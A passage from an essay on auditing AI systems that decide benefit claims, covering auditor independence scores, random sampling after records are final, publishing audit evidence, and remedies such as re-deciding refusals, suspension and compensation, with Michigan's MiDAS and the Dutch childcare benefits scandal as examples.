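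Auditors in New York and under the Digital Services Act usually get a 2 on the first scale, because they work for separate firms but the organization they examine chooses and pays them. For a 3, someone else must appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have an enforceable right to the evidence. A state auditor whose staff read the payslips themselves, from records the office had committed to a court, would score 3, 3 and 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a provisional minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems, which these scores meet.

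They also calculate how many faults an audit might miss when the auditor lacks independence, using the example of an AI agent that checks invoices. If an internal team reviews the agent with a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs, the audit catches 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed in two categories and none in two others. An outside firm with different technology and tamper-resistant records catches 77% to 90%. These figures come from assumed probabilities, not measurements, so only the direction of the difference deserves much trust. The lowest-score rule is also rough, since a 2 on one scale may not be equivalent to a 2 on another, but it prevents an auditor's prestige from making up for worthless evidence.

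An independent audit isn't necessarily useful. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance". For example, even a fully independent New York auditor would still calculate impact ratios without asking who was qualified.

### Selection, records and publication

The operator must have no influence over which cases the auditor sees. Drawing claims at random from March isn't enough if the operator knows in January that the auditor will choose March, because it can put extra staff on that month's claims and let the AI decide alone for the rest of the year. The auditor should draw from the whole year's claims after the year has ended, or pick a month at random once the records for all twelve are final.

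As in elections, a compliance audit should check that the records are complete before the sample is drawn. The law needs to specify what happens if they are not. The March audit counted each missing file in the sample as a wrong decision, but that method cannot account for claims that never reached the list. If bank records show 1,200 more payments than the office recorded, the audit should fail without any sampling.

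Without exposing anyone's income, the auditor can publish the final fingerprint covering all the records, the dice rolls, the numbers of the claims drawn, how many decisions were wrong and in what way, and the running value of T. Each applicant can then confirm that their claim was on the list. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform publishes its auditor's report but can remove confidential information first, so a reader may see a conclusion without the evidence for it.

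### What should follow a failure

An election audit that cannot confirm the result leads to a full hand count. Officials and candidates know this before the audit begins, so nobody can bargain over the consequence afterwards. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that receives an unfavorable audit has a month to say what it will do, and it can depart from the auditor's recommendations if it gives reasons.

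The law should distinguish between an audit that fails to confirm the promised error rate and one that shows the rate is higher. An office with a true error rate of 1.8% has kept its promise of at most 2%, but an audit limited to 3,000 reviews will usually fail to confirm it. Shutting down such an office would be unfair, but it could reasonably be required to stop advertising the 2% figure or pay for a larger sample. Heavier consequences should wait until the auditor's second statistic shows that the rate is above 2%.

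Re-deciding every case is the closest equivalent to a hand count. Suppose 3% of March's 100,000 decisions were wrong. Reviewing every decision at half an hour each would take 50,000 hours. At $40 an hour, that is $2 million, or about $670 for each of the 3,000 errors. If 20,000 of the decisions were refusals and half the errors were among them, reviewing only the refusals would cost $400,000, or about $270 per error. This would help the people most likely to be in need but leave the overpayments uncorrected.

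Michigan did something similar after its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. MiDAS applied programmed rules and was not a language model. Agency staff later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided with no human involvement and found no fraud in 93% of them. The review identified people to repay, but some had already gone bankrupt.

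Suspending the system doesn't correct past errors, and the office needs another way to decide claims in the meantime. Deciding 100,000 claims a month by hand would take about 300 full-time staff, and if the office had only 50, most applicants would wait months for an answer. If tired staff got 4% of claims wrong, suspension would raise the error rate. Going back to the last version that passed an audit is often better, and an office with open weights can do this because nobody can withdraw its copy. Suspension makes most sense where an error could kill someone or where the errors are concentrated in one kind of decision. In the second case, the office could suspend the AI for only those decisions, for instance by letting it keep approving claims but requiring a person to make every refusal.

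Compensation has the opposite weakness, since it helps people already harmed but lets the system keep running. It also depends on finding those people. An audit that found a 3% error rate after 1,350 reviews would have identified about 40 wrong decisions and left some 2,960 people unaware that theirs was wrong. The office could write to everyone it had refused and offer a new decision by a person, though those with the least time and help would be the least likely to reply. After wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, the Dutch government offered a flat €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim, so that they didn't have to wait for officials to calculate every loss.

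For the benefits office, the best rule would combine these measures. Once an audit shows that the error rate is over the limit, people should immediately take over all refusals and re-decide those from the audited period, and the office should pay what it owes with interest. Overpaid applicants should keep the money unless they lied, because the office made the mistake. The office would know in advance what a failed audit would cost, and could compare that with the cost of checking more decisions before sending them out.
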